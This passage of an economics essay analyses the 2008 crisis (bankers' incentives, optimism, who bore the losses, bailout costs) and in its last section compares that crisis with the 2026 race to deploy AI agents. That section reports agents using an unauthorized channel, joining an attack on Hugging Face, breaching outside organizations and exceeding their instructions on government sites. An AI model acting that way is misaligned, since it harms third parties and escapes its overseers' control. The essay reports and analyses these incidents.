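Fahlenbrach and Stulz's result counts against the idea that executives enriched themselves by betraying their shareholders, but it is weaker evidence on whether bankers gambled with other people's money. The study compared executives' interests with those of shareholders, and shareholders can gain from thin capital at their lenders' expense. A chief executive with a large stake in the bank would have the same reason to want thin capital, so executives and shareholders may have been taking the risk together.

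Ing-Haw Cheng, Harrison Hong and José Scheinkman reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Yesterday's Heroes* (2015). Financial firms that took more risk also paid their executives more than other firms of the same size. This may be because riskier firms have to pay more, rather than because high pay encourages risk. A manager who has to keep $10 million in shares that could easily halve will want more pay than one whose shares rarely move by a tenth. Consistent with this, they found that the riskiness of a firm's shares many years earlier predicted high pay later. The riskier firms also tended to have more institutional investors, the shareholders best able to influence pay, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that executives set their own pay without the owners' knowledge.

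### How optimists get promoted

There is good evidence that the bankers' optimism was sincere, but it does not explain why optimists held so many of the important jobs. Competition may have put them there.

Imagine 100 managers at different lenders in 2001. Half think a crash is very unlikely and lend freely, while the other half are worried and hold back. While prices rise, the worried managers report lower profits. Suppose 30% of them quit or lose their jobs each year, and boards replace them with people with better recent results, who are nearly always optimists. After five years, about eight of the original 50 worried managers are left (50 × 0.7⁵), and optimists hold nearly all of the other 92 jobs.

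Nobody in this example has lied or even changed his mind. Anyone who examined the managers' house purchases in 2006 would correctly conclude that they sincerely expected prices to hold up. But they hold those jobs because the industry rewarded people who acted on that belief, so sincere belief and incentives are each part of the explanation.

The 30% is invented. Direct evidence would require records of what managers believed before their promotions, which are hard to find, but there is some indirect evidence. Prince said that his bank's bankers would leave if it sat out the market. Cheng and colleagues found that staff at the firms whose shares did worst in the crisis, such as Lehman and Countrywide, also did worse with their own homes than staff at the firms whose shares did best, by 6.7 percentage points.

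That pattern has other possible causes. Working at Lehman may have made people optimistic, because people whose bonuses depend on selling mortgages have good reason not to dwell on what could go wrong, and colleagues who agree with each other rarely hear objections. Cheng and colleagues mention this kind of groupthink and point out that incentives and mistaken beliefs can reinforce each other. Their tests cannot show why the staff were unaware.

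Foote and colleagues prefer to keep the two explanations separate. They argue that the bubbles in Dutch tulips and 1920s Florida land needed neither securitization nor lax underwriting. This is a fair objection to the claim that bad incentives started the housing boom. It is a weaker objection to selection, which could follow any long rise in prices. Selection explains who was making the decisions by 2006, but not why house prices took off.

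### Can a sincere optimist defect?

Defection requires some awareness of the risk, and the shared-error view makes that awareness harder to show. A mortgage trader who bought a bigger house in 2005 had misjudged house prices, and it would be unfair to call him a defector for failing to foresee a crash.

But a bank whose own analysts put the chance of very heavy losses at one in twenty knew about the risk. If it then borrowed so much that its lenders would bear most of those losses, its belief that the losses were unlikely only partly excuses it.

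Selection makes the word "mistake" harder to apply. When a company overrules or loses the people who see a danger, the managers who remain may honestly not see it, but the company was still warned. At Countrywide, for example, John McMurray's warnings reached the president. Mozilo sold shares while he privately doubted some of the company's loans, so he also fits the incentive view better than most of the people in these studies. Where no one inside a firm ever raised a doubt, "mistake" is the better word, even if the firm's way of promoting people helps explain the silence.

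Whether bankers knew the risk matters less to rival lenders, because a cautious bank loses the same customers either way. Bankers who believe their loans are safe may be harder to stop than those who know the risk, because a warning about their own losses will not persuade them.

### Why the remedies differ

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) point out that much of the regulation of bankers' pay after the crisis assumed that incentives had led executives to take excessive risks. If that assumption is right, the natural remedies are to take back bonuses when the profits behind them disappear, make executives hold shares for longer, and make lenders keep part of each loan they sell. In the example with break-even chances of 17% and 4%, a crash would have to cost the executive $250 million instead of $60 million for his interests to match the firm's.

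These measures do little if the bankers are mistaken about house prices. Foote and colleagues argue that a lender who expects prices to keep rising will willingly keep part of every loan, and that a borrower who expects this too will ignore a warning about higher payments. They would rather make housing finance able to withstand a large fall in prices, since economists cannot reliably predict when one will come. Bebchuk and colleagues answer that regulators should change pay that rewards short-term results even if optimism caused this crisis, because such pay could help cause another.

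If competition promotes optimists, changing how firms choose and judge people would help most. Rajan's theory of managers' reputations also points to such changes. Cheng and colleagues suspect that changing pay alone may not be enough and suggest that the financial system might benefit from securities that reward people for finding out about rare disasters.

Higher capital requirements help under any of these explanations. The bank with leverage of 10 to 1 survived its crash year, and would have done so whether its managers were cynical, mistaken or just the optimists who remained. Regulators can also misjudge risk, as they did when they underestimated the risk of mortgage securities, but a simple limit on leverage would depend less on anyone's forecast.

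## Who bore the losses

The less capital a firm has, the sooner its losses reach other people. In the crash, losses reached households that had never dealt with subprime lenders and banks that had refused to compete with them.

| Group | Loss or gain | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who lost homes | 7.8 million foreclosures | Homes sold at foreclosure auctions, 2007 to 2016 |
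| Homeowners as a whole | $9.1 trillion | Fall in home values minus mortgage debt, 2005 to 2011 |
| Workers | 8.7 million jobs | Fall in employers' payrolls, early 2008 to early 2010 |
| Shareholders | About $240 billion at Citigroup alone | Fall in the value of the shares that existed at the end of 2006, over ten years |
| Bondholders | About 91 cents per dollar at Lehman, almost nothing at rescued firms | Price of Lehman's bonds in October 2008 |
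| Depositors | Nothing within the insurance limit | Deposit insurance payments |
| Taxpayers | $498 billion | Market value of the help the government gave, minus what it got in return |
| Surviving banks | About $73 billion | Fall in the deposit-insurance fund, which banks had to refill |
| Executives | Gain of about $1.1 billion | Net gain of the top five at Bear Stearns and at Lehman, 2000 to 2008 |

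These rows can't be added up because they overlap. A worker who lost his job and then his house appears in three of them. Some losses were also another person's gain. For example, a family that bought at the peak in 2006 lost money that the seller kept.

### Homes and jobs

The foreclosure figure comes from CoreLogic, a property data company, which counts a foreclosure as complete when the home sells at auction to an outside buyer or the lender. Some of these families would have lost their homes even without a crash. Completed foreclosures averaged 21,000 a month from 2000 to 2006, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CoreLogic Reports 767,000 Foreclosures Completed in 2012* (2013). At that rate, ten years would have brought about 2.5 million, so the excess was about 5.3 million. This is approximate because CoreLogic's data cover only about 85% of American foreclosures. The monthly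 number peaked at about 120,000 in September 2010, more than a year after the recession ended.

The home equity figure, from GAO's *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013), probably overstates the harm. House prices fell nearly 29% from April 2006 to June 2009, but they had more than doubled in the previous ten years. A family that bought a house for $100,000 in 1996 could have seen its value rise to $200,000 and then fall to $142,000. The family lost $58,000 in gains it had never paid for, though it may have borrowed against them. A family that bought the same house for $200,000 in 2006 with 10% down lost its whole deposit and owed far more than the house was worth.

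The job losses are harder to dismiss as the end of a bubble. Payroll employment fell by 8.7 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Unemployment peaked at about 10% in October 2009 and stayed above 8% for more than three years. The GAO cites research which found that workers who lost their jobs in the 1982 recession were still earning 20% less than comparable workers 15 to 20 years later. If the same happened after 2008, many of the workers who lost their jobs are still earning less than they otherwise would.

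### Investors, depositors and surviving banks

Shareholders lost heavily at the firms that took the most risk. At the end of 2006, Citigroup had about 4.9 billion shares, worth nearly $56 each. They lost almost 90% of their value over the next ten years. Shareholders of Lehman, Washington Mutual, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac who hadn't sold in time lost nearly everything.

Bondholders' losses depended mostly on whether the government rescued the firm. In October 2008 an auction to settle insurance contracts on Lehman's debt priced its bonds at about 8.6 cents on the dollar, although the bankrupt estate later paid creditors considerably more. The government rescued Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Citigroup, and their bondholders were paid in full. They had lent on the same assumption as Lehman's bondholders, that the firm was sound or the government would save it.

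Insured depositors lost nothing. When IndyMac, a California mortgage lender, failed in July 2008, about 10,000 customers had some $1 billion above the $100,000 insurance limit, and the FDIC at first paid them only half of it. Congress later applied a new limit of $250,000 to banks that had failed since the start of 2008, and many of these customers got the rest of their money back.

The FDIC pays depositors from a fund that banks finance through premiums. *The financial crisis bailouts* (Lucas, 2019) reports that the fund fell from about $52 billion before the crisis to a low of minus $20.9 billion. By law, the FDIC must recover such losses from solvent banks. At the end of 2009 it made them pay three years of premiums in advance, so it never had to borrow from the Treasury. By June 2018 the fund held $97.6 billion. The charge did not depend on whether a bank had helped cause the failures,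 and Lucas concludes that strong banks subsidize weak ones.

### Which households lost most

Poor households lost a larger share of their wealth than rich ones, though fewer dollars. Pfeffer, Danziger and Schoeni (2013), in *Wealth Disparities before and after the Great Recession*, found this pattern by wealth, income, education and race. According to The Century Foundation's *A Tale of Two Recoveries*, the bottom four-fifths of households by wealth lost 39.1% of their net worth from 2007 to 2010, compared with 14% for the top fifth. The poor were also more likely to lose their homes. In the survey behind *A growing socioeconomic divide*, 6% of people in the bottom third by socioeconomic status had lost their home since the recession, compared with 1.4% in the top third.

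Much of the difference is due to leverage, which magnifies a household's losses as it does a bank's. *The Decline of African-American and Hispanic Wealth since the Great Recession* (Wolff, 2018) reports that in 2007 Black households had $55 of debt for every $100 of net worth, and so $155 of assets. Homes made up 54% of those assets, or about $84. A 29% fall in house prices would therefore have cost them about $24 of every $100 of net worth. White households had $18 of debt per $100 of net worth and held 31% of their assets in homes, so the same fall would have cost them about $11. Hispanic households would have lost about $23.

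These are averages, and the holdings of very rich white families affect them strongly. Medians describe the household in the middle. The figures below are from the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances, as presented in the campaign group AFREF's *Cost of the 2008-2010 Financial Crisis* (2020).

| Median net worth (2016 dollars) | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 | Change, 2007 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
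| White | $198,300 | $144,300 | $146,400 | $171,000 | −14% |
| Black | $24,400 | $17,600 | $13,600 | $17,100 | −30% |
| Hispanic | $24,400 | $17,900 | $14,200 | $20,600 | −16% |

From 2007 to 2010, median wealth fell by almost the same proportion, 27 or 28%, for white, Black and Hispanic households. The typical white household also had most of its wealth in its home, so it was hit about as hard as the others. The white median then steadied, while the Black and Hispanic medians each fell by more than a fifth between 2010 and 2013. Wolff found that Black and Hispanic households earned a better return on their wealth than white households from 2010 to 2016, but they also drew down more of their savings, which offset the gain. Unemployment and foreclosures seem the most likely reasons.

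The recovery mostly benefited people who owned shares. Kuhn, Schularick and Steins (2019), in *Income and Wealth Inequality in America, 1949-2016*, linked household surveys going back to the late 1940s. They found that the middle class held mainly houses, with large mortgages, while the rich held mainly businesses and shares. Share prices recovered quickly after the crash and house prices didn't, which produced the largest jump in wealth inequality since the Second World War. Before the crash, mortgages had increased households' gains from rising house prices. The wealth of the poorer half of households roughly doubled relative to their income between 1971 and 2007, almost entirely because of those price rises. The crash erased some of these gains after many households had already spent them or borrowed against them.

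Some of the damage lasted into the next decade. Equitable Growth's *New wealth data show that the economic expansion after the Great Recession* reports that the middle fifth of Black households by wealth still had 10% less in 2019 than in 2007.

### Did the government make a profit?

In 2012 President Obama said of the bank rescues, "We got back every dime". By September 2018 the news organization ProPublica's running tally showed the government about $97 billion ahead on its main rescue programmes. Lucas puts the cost of the bailouts at $498 billion, but both figures can be right because they measure different things.

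According to ProPublica, the Treasury had paid Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac $187 billion by 2014 and received $245 billion in dividends, a surplus of $58 billion. In the early years, the companies often had to draw more money from the Treasury to pay its dividend, which inflates both totals but doesn't change the difference. From 2012 the Treasury took all of the companies' profits, and most of the surplus exists because housing recovered.

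Lucas asks what the help was worth on the day the government gave it. Suppose the government puts $100 billion into a failing bank in return for shares. The bank has an 80% chance of recovering, in which case the government gets back $115 billion. Otherwise it gets back only $20 billion. On average, the government gets back $96 billion, $4 billion less than it paid. Private investors would pay less than $96 billion for the same shares, because they would have to wait for the money and because the bad outcome would come in a depression, when a loss hurts most. If they would pay $80 billion, the government has given away $20 billion, even though it has an 80% chance of later reporting a $15 billion profit.

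This method is called fair value, and it gives the following costs.

| Programme | Fair-value cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 311 |
| Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the main fund for rescuing banks | 90 |
| Federal Housing Administration mortgage guarantees | 60 |
| Federal Reserve emergency lending | 21 |
| Wider deposit insurance | 10 |
| Small Business Lending Fund, for small banks | 6 |
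| Total | 498 |

The estimated cost of rescuing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac depends heavily on the date of the estimate. As of 2006, when a collapse seemed unlikely, the expected cost over the next ten years was about $8 billion. At the time of the rescue it was $311 billion, and by 2014 the cash accounts showed a gain. The $311 billion figure is the one to use in judging whether the help was generous, because policymakers had to decide at the time of the rescue.

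Lucas defends fair value on the grounds that the government can borrow cheaply only because taxpayers have to cover any loss, through higher taxes or lower spending. Taxpayers are in effect shareholders in the rescue, and shareholders expect payment for risk. Lucas is responding to the objection that prices in a panic are too low, so a government that can borrow cheaply and wait for years may be able to buy good assets at a discount, in which case fair value exaggerates what it gave away. I find the response mostly convincing, though how much payment taxpayers should expect in the middle of a panic is still open to argument.

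Some of the smaller estimates are rough. The $10 billion for deposit insurance is based on a 10% chance that the FDIC would have used its whole $500 billion credit line and repaid only 80% of it, and Lucas admits these numbers are arbitrary. The estimate for TARP is firmer. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) put the cost of the money disbursed by the end of 2008 at $64 billion, and a separate official panel arrived at $78 billion. Lucas added an allowance for further spending expected at the time. In cash, TARP eventually lost about $30 billion, mainly on AIG, the car companies and grants to prevent foreclosures.

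The government got back more cash than it put into its largest rescues, but calling that a profit is misleading. Taxpayers took a risk worth about half a trillion dollars without being properly paid for it, and were lucky that it turned out well. *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts*, the published version of Lucas's study (2019), puts the total at about 3.5% of a year's GDP.

Most of that value went to the firms' unsecured creditors, the lenders who held no collateral. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac account for more than three-fifths of the total, and their bonds recovered when the government stepped in. Nobody has published a full list of the bondholders, but China was a large one. In June 2009 it held $454 billion of long-term debt issued by American government-backed agencies.

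Shareholders benefited earlier, because the expectation of a rescue let their firms borrow more cheaply, though customers may have shared that benefit. Bondholders gained little in those years because they accepted lower interest in return for the implied protection. The creditors who gained from the bailout were therefore largely different people from the shareholders who had profited from the expectation of one. The $60 billion for the Federal Housing Administration went to ordinary borrowers, because its guarantees let them get cheaper mortgages than private lenders would have offered.

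A rescue can also create more value than it costs. Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales estimated that the capital injections into the largest banks in October 2008 raised the value of their shares and debt by $131 billion and cost taxpayers between $25 billion and $47 billion. The gain exceeded the cost because the injections made expensive bankruptcies less likely. That is a reason to think the rescue was worthwhile, but most of the gain went to the banks' creditors.

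### Output that nobody produced

The bailouts were a small part of the harm compared with the economy's lost output. Economists estimate this loss by comparing actual output with a projection of output without the crisis, and their estimates range from under $6 trillion to more than $20 trillion.

| Estimate of lost US output | $ trillion | How long the loss is assumed to last |
|---|---|---|
| CBO in 2012, as reported by the GAO | 5.7 | Until 2018 |
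| Atkinson and colleagues | 6 to 14 | Until 2023 |
| Higher figure reported by the GAO | More than 13 | Very long, or for good |
| Barnichon and colleagues | About 21 | For good |

*How Bad Was It?* (Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum, 2013), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, shows how much the estimated loss depends on the path output is assumed to have taken without the crisis. One version assumes that output per person would have kept growing by 2.1% a year, as it had since 1984. Another uses output per working-age adult, which implies slower growth in total output because the population is aging. By 2023 the first path is 11.9% above the CBO's pre-crisis estimate of what the economy could produce, and the second is only 4.9% above it. The two paths are close in 2012, so most of the difference between them comes from projections for years after the paper was written.

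They also allow that record oil prices might have caused a mild recession in 2008 anyway, with unemployment of about 6.5%. In that case, the financial crisis caused only the losses beyond those of the mild recession. If the recovery proved as slow as forecasters then expected, the upper estimate would rise from 90% of a year's output to 165%.

Barnichon, Matthes and Ziegenbein (2018), in *The Financial Crisis at 10*, estimate how much of the lost output was due to the crisis. They measure financial stress by the extra interest that companies pay on their bonds compared with the government, after subtracting compensation for the risk of default. They use data from 1973 to 2006 to estimate how output usually responded to this measure, then estimate what would have happened without the financial shocks of 2007 and 2008. They find that there would have been a mild recession, with output falling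 by 1.5%. By the end of 2017, actual output was about 12 percentage points below the path expected before the crisis. Without the shocks it would have been about 5 points below, so they attribute the other 7 to the crisis.

They convert this 7% loss of output into a loss of $70,000 for every American. Output per person in 2007 was about $50,000, and 7% of that is $3,500 a year. If the loss continues forever and a dollar next year is worth 5% less than a dollar today, the total is $3,500 ÷ 0.05, or $70,000. Multiplying by about 300 million people gives the $21 trillion in the table. If the loss instead lasted 15 years, the total would be about $36,000 each, so about half of the $70,000 depends on the assumption that output never catches up.

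The CBO instead attributes much of the shortfall to slower trends that began before the recession. Barnichon and colleagues also extrapolate from mostly mild episodes to a severe one, and they say economists don't yet understand well why a financial shock should reduce output for so long. I would treat their figure as the high end of a plausible range and the Dallas estimate as the middle.

They also found that tighter financial conditions reduced output a lot, while easier ones raised it very little. If that held before 2007, the easy credit of the boom gave the wider economy few gains to offset the later losses.

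### How much fell on the firms

No study divides the total harm between the firms that took the risk and everyone else, but a rough estimate is possible. In April 2010 the International Monetary Fund estimated that American banks would lose about $885 billion on loans and securities between 2007 and 2010. If the total harm is that sum plus $6 trillion to $14 trillion of lost output, the banks bore 6% to 13% of it. With the $21 trillion estimate, their share falls to about 4%.

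The calculation is rough. The $885 billion includes losses at cautious banks and leaves out Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and investors abroad. The government also covered some of the losses, and not all of the lost output was the lenders' fault. Even doubling the firms' losses to $1.8 trillion and using the lowest estimate of lost output would leave the firms' share below a quarter.

At least three-quarters of the harm therefore seems to have fallen on people outside the firms. This easily meets the requirement that defection involve a shared loss. It also means that a bank could have judged its own risks perfectly and still taken far too many from the public's point of view, because most of the harm would not appear in its accounts.

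### Settlements and convictions

Courts and regulators can make those who caused the losses pay for some of them. When UBS agreed to pay $1.4 billion in August 2023, the Justice Department said it had collected more than $36 billion in civil penalties over mortgage securities from before the crisis. That is 0.6% of the lowest Dallas estimate of lost output, though private lawsuits and other agencies' cases add a good deal more. Citigroup had settled for $7 billion in 2014 and Goldman Sachs for about $5 billion in 2016, and Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase reached larger settlements. These headline amounts include help for homeowners, such as reduced mortgage balances, which cost a bank less than their face value if the borrower was never going to repay in full.

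The companies paid the penalties, so their shareholders bore the losses, and many of those shareholders had bought after the boom. If a fifth of a bank's shares pass to new owners each year, only about 17% are still with the original owners after eight years (0.8⁸). Strictly, the loss falls on whoever owns the shares when investors first realize how large the penalty will be, because the share price drops then and later buyers pay less. But in most of these cases, this happened years after 2006. The executives who had collected bonuses on the loans seldom contributed to the penalties.

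Very few senior bankers went to prison. The best-known exception is Kareem Serageldin of Credit Suisse, who received a 30-month sentence in 2013 for inflating the value of mortgage bonds to hide losses. Lee Farkas, chairman of the mortgage lender Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, received 30 years in 2011 for a $2.9 billion fraud. Prosecutors also convicted dozens of people from smaller banks. But nobody who had run one of the largest American banks or investment banks faced criminal charges over the crisis, and prosecutors dropped their inquiry into Mozilo in 2011. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, more than 800 bank officials went to jail, according to the New York Times.

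Part of the reason is that fraud requires intent, which prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt. In 2009 a jury acquitted two Bear Stearns fund managers whose private emails were gloomier than what they told investors. Fraud can be hard to establish even in civil cases, where the standard of proof is lower. In 2013 a jury found Countrywide liable for selling bad loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as good ones, and the judge later ordered its owner, Bank of America, to pay $1.27 billion. An appeals court overturned the judgment in 2016, holding that deliberately breaking a promise about loan quality is not fraud unless the seller already meant to break it when making it.

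Critics say that prosecutors were also too timid. Eric Holder, then attorney general, told the Senate in March 2013 that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges might damage the economy. He later said that no bank was too big to indict. His concern applied to charges against whole banks, so it doesn't explain why prosecutors brought so few cases against individuals, whom a bank can replace. There is evidence that many bankers sincerely expected house prices to hold up, and this is probably a better explanation, since honest optimism is a defence to fraud.

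## Aggressive deployment of AI agents compared with the lending race

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. In 2026, the companies that build agents multiplied their revenue and several times found that their agents had entered other organizations' systems without permission. A company deploys agents aggressively when it releases them with more autonomy or less testing than careful rivals accept, to gain users or speed. That looks a lot like a lender loosening its standards, and some of the executives involved have explained their position much as Prince explained Citigroup's.

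### The record of 2026

The best financial figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the Claude developer filed in October before selling shares to the public. Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* lists the main ones.

| Anthropic, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 41 | 386 | 4,585 | 16,286 |
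| Operating loss | 551 | 2,980 | 8,060 | 693 |
| Net loss | 1,531 | 8,309 | 41,965 | 80,748 |

Anthropic's last net loss looks worse than it is, because about 90% of it is a non-cash charge. The charge arose mainly because the company's rising value made the notes that investors could convert into shares more valuable. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

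OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has not published accounts of this kind. Its chief financial officer said annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. In late September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. That figure is uncertain, especially because a report less than seven weeks earlier had given a little over $40 billion.

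The most serious known incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing its agents. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized channel, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These numbers come from an investigation by the evaluation group METR, reported in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the incident as the first confirmed case of a leading AI company losing control of a model it was testing.

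Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, OpenAI said its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026) reports that in one case agents collected public information from the SEC and posted it elsewhere on the internet (*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The SEC said nobody had accessed non-public information, and the Department of Education found no effect on its website or databases. The evaluation group Transluce said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

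OpenAI halted training of its latest models in July and again in September. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. It also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model, after worse results in safety tests, Exame reports, citing the Wall Street Journal. On 30 September a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

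### Who gains and who pays

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about three and a half times its revenue for all of 2025. As with the mortgage lenders, growth alone doesn't show that recklessness is profitable, and Anthropic presents itself as more careful than its competitors.

Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, which is the closest thing to a test of whether early release helps a company. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. That is his own estimate, and he had an interest in showing that Anthropic makes sacrifices, but it suggests that early release gives a company some advantage.

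The gains also differ in kind from those of the lending boom. New Century booked a profit on loans that would later lose money for somebody else. More than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). These customers can see fairly soon whether an agent does useful work, and can stop paying if it doesn't. Much of the revenue is therefore probably payment for something of value, though the gains may also include savings from reduced testing, whose consequences have yet to appear.

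Outsiders bore some of the harm from these incidents, as they bore some of the losses from lending. Hugging Face and the organizations that Anthropic's models breached had to deal with intrusions by agents that other companies were testing. A company can compensate the victims of accidents of this size. Anthropic, for example, held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

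A very large accident, however, could cost more than Anthropic could pay. The Dallas study's lowest estimate of the output lost in the 2008 crisis was $6 trillion, about 46 times Anthropic's cash. Before the listing, some investors valued the whole company at about $1.5 trillion, a quarter of that loss, and its value would presumably collapse after a disaster it had caused. Lawyers call a firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might do "judgment-proof". Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats this as a source of moral hazard. Being judgment-proof caps what the owners can lose, as limited liability did for the shareholders of the thinly capitalized bank.

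### The cost of stopping alone

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow down unless their rivals do too. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that he called the six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Meanwhile, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

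Yet in 2026 companies held back without waiting for each other. OpenAI halted training twice and gave up a major release, and Anthropic delayed its next model. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. An index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but it is hard to see any sign that they punished Anthropic for it.

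These were partial measures. Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to make up some of the lost time, and both companies kept selling their existing models. Citigroup could likewise have taken a smaller share of each buyout loan without leaving the business. These examples don't show that a company could stop for a year and keep its competitive position.

Prince feared that his bankers would leave if Citigroup sat out the market. Amodei reports the opposite pressure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that the companies they turned down became more interested in the practice when the recruits told them why. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The departure of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September because he thought that neither it nor OpenAI was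 acting responsibly, also suggests that such practices affect where people work. If enough skilled people choose employers this way, reckless companies will lose staff, which seldom happened to reckless mortgage lenders in 2005. However, people who care less about safety can fill the vacancies, and the company would then lose its cautious employees much as the lenders lost their worried managers.

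### Late losses and shared failures

The loans in the New Century pool were about a year old when the rating agencies downgraded the securities backed by them. Agents' mistakes have come to light faster. OpenAI made its first halt in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed the earliest of its breaches after about three months. A company can therefore learn of a problem while the people who made the decision are still in their jobs. But this is true only of failures that somebody notices, and a fault that an agent leaves in a customer's software might stay hidden for years.

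Losses that arrive together are a stronger parallel. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula from bank lending. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the share lost in a default, times the amount lent. For an agent they propose:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

An agent's blast radius is how much it can affect. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of corrupting a firm's 20,000 customer records, and each record costs $50 to repair, the expected harm is 0.001 × 20,000 × $50, or $1,000 a year.

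If 1,000 firms each use such an agent, their combined expected loss is $1 million a year. If the agents fail independently, about one firm has a $1 million accident in a typical year. But if they all run on the same model and one fault affects every copy, the firms lose nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $1 billion in the other. The average loss is the same, but the losses come all at once, as they did for super-senior CDO layers, and adding more firms makes the bad year worse.

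Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve System employees writing in a personal capacity, conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring afterwards cannot remove the shared risk. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave measuring the real risks to later work. Buying from several suppliers may also help less than it seems to, because different models can fail together if developers trained them on similar data (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*).

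The Hugging Face attack gives some evidence on this. About 95% of the agents ran on the same internal OpenAI model, according to Holland & Knight, and roughly 700 of the 1,200 took part in the attack. One model caused a large-scale failure, but more than a third of the agents did not participate, so copies of a model do not always behave alike.

### Would the government rescue an AI company?

Of the conditions that made lax lending profitable, the expectation of a government rescue has the weakest counterpart in AI so far. Investors lent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at low interest rates because they assumed the government would rescue them. Nobody has shown that lenders to AI companies make the same assumption. Cash and short-term investments made up nearly nine-tenths of Anthropic's assets in June, so it did not depend on overnight lenders as Lehman did.

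There are still reasons to watch for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters", and a government that believes this might well prop up a leading company. The borrowing may also be elsewhere in the industry. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, discusses talks about the chipmaker Nvidia guaranteeing $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre. The data centre might cost more than $500 billion, of which $350 billion would go on Nvidia's chips. He thinks a supplier can sensibly sell such insurance. Nvidia would then both supply the chips and bear much of the loss if demand failed.

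A financial rescue would do little for the victims of an agent's accident. Rescuing Citigroup spared its creditors losses and arguably prevented further failures. Rescuing an AI company after a destructive cyberattack would protect its investors but would not repair the damage.

### Caution that outsiders cannot check

In Rajan's account, bank managers loosen lending standards together because outsiders can see a bank's earnings but not the quality of its loans. Outsiders have similar trouble checking Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough.

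A second measure has the same weakness. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

Even so, the blog's author believes that Anthropic did move the date, because the October prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement in it would carry legal risk. In the prospectus, Anthropic also listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Going public therefore makes some kinds of caution more credible, although Countrywide was also a public company and still joined the race in subprime lending.

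Amodei's answer is to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported the commitment in September, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, and the November essay says the evaluators have begun work. This helps a careful company if customers, recruits and regulators can then tell it from one that only claims to be careful. JPMorgan's managers had no such way to judge their rivals during the lending boom.

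### Asking for a rule

In June 2007 Prince asked regulators to order all the banks to tighten their terms, because he thought one bank could not do it alone and antitrust law forbade an agreement. AI companies repeated nearly every step of that argument in 2026.

In February Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. According to Semafor, it dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes Prince's position company policy, though Citigroup had never promised to stop. In June Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one. Over the summer an employee petition also called for pacing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it very important.

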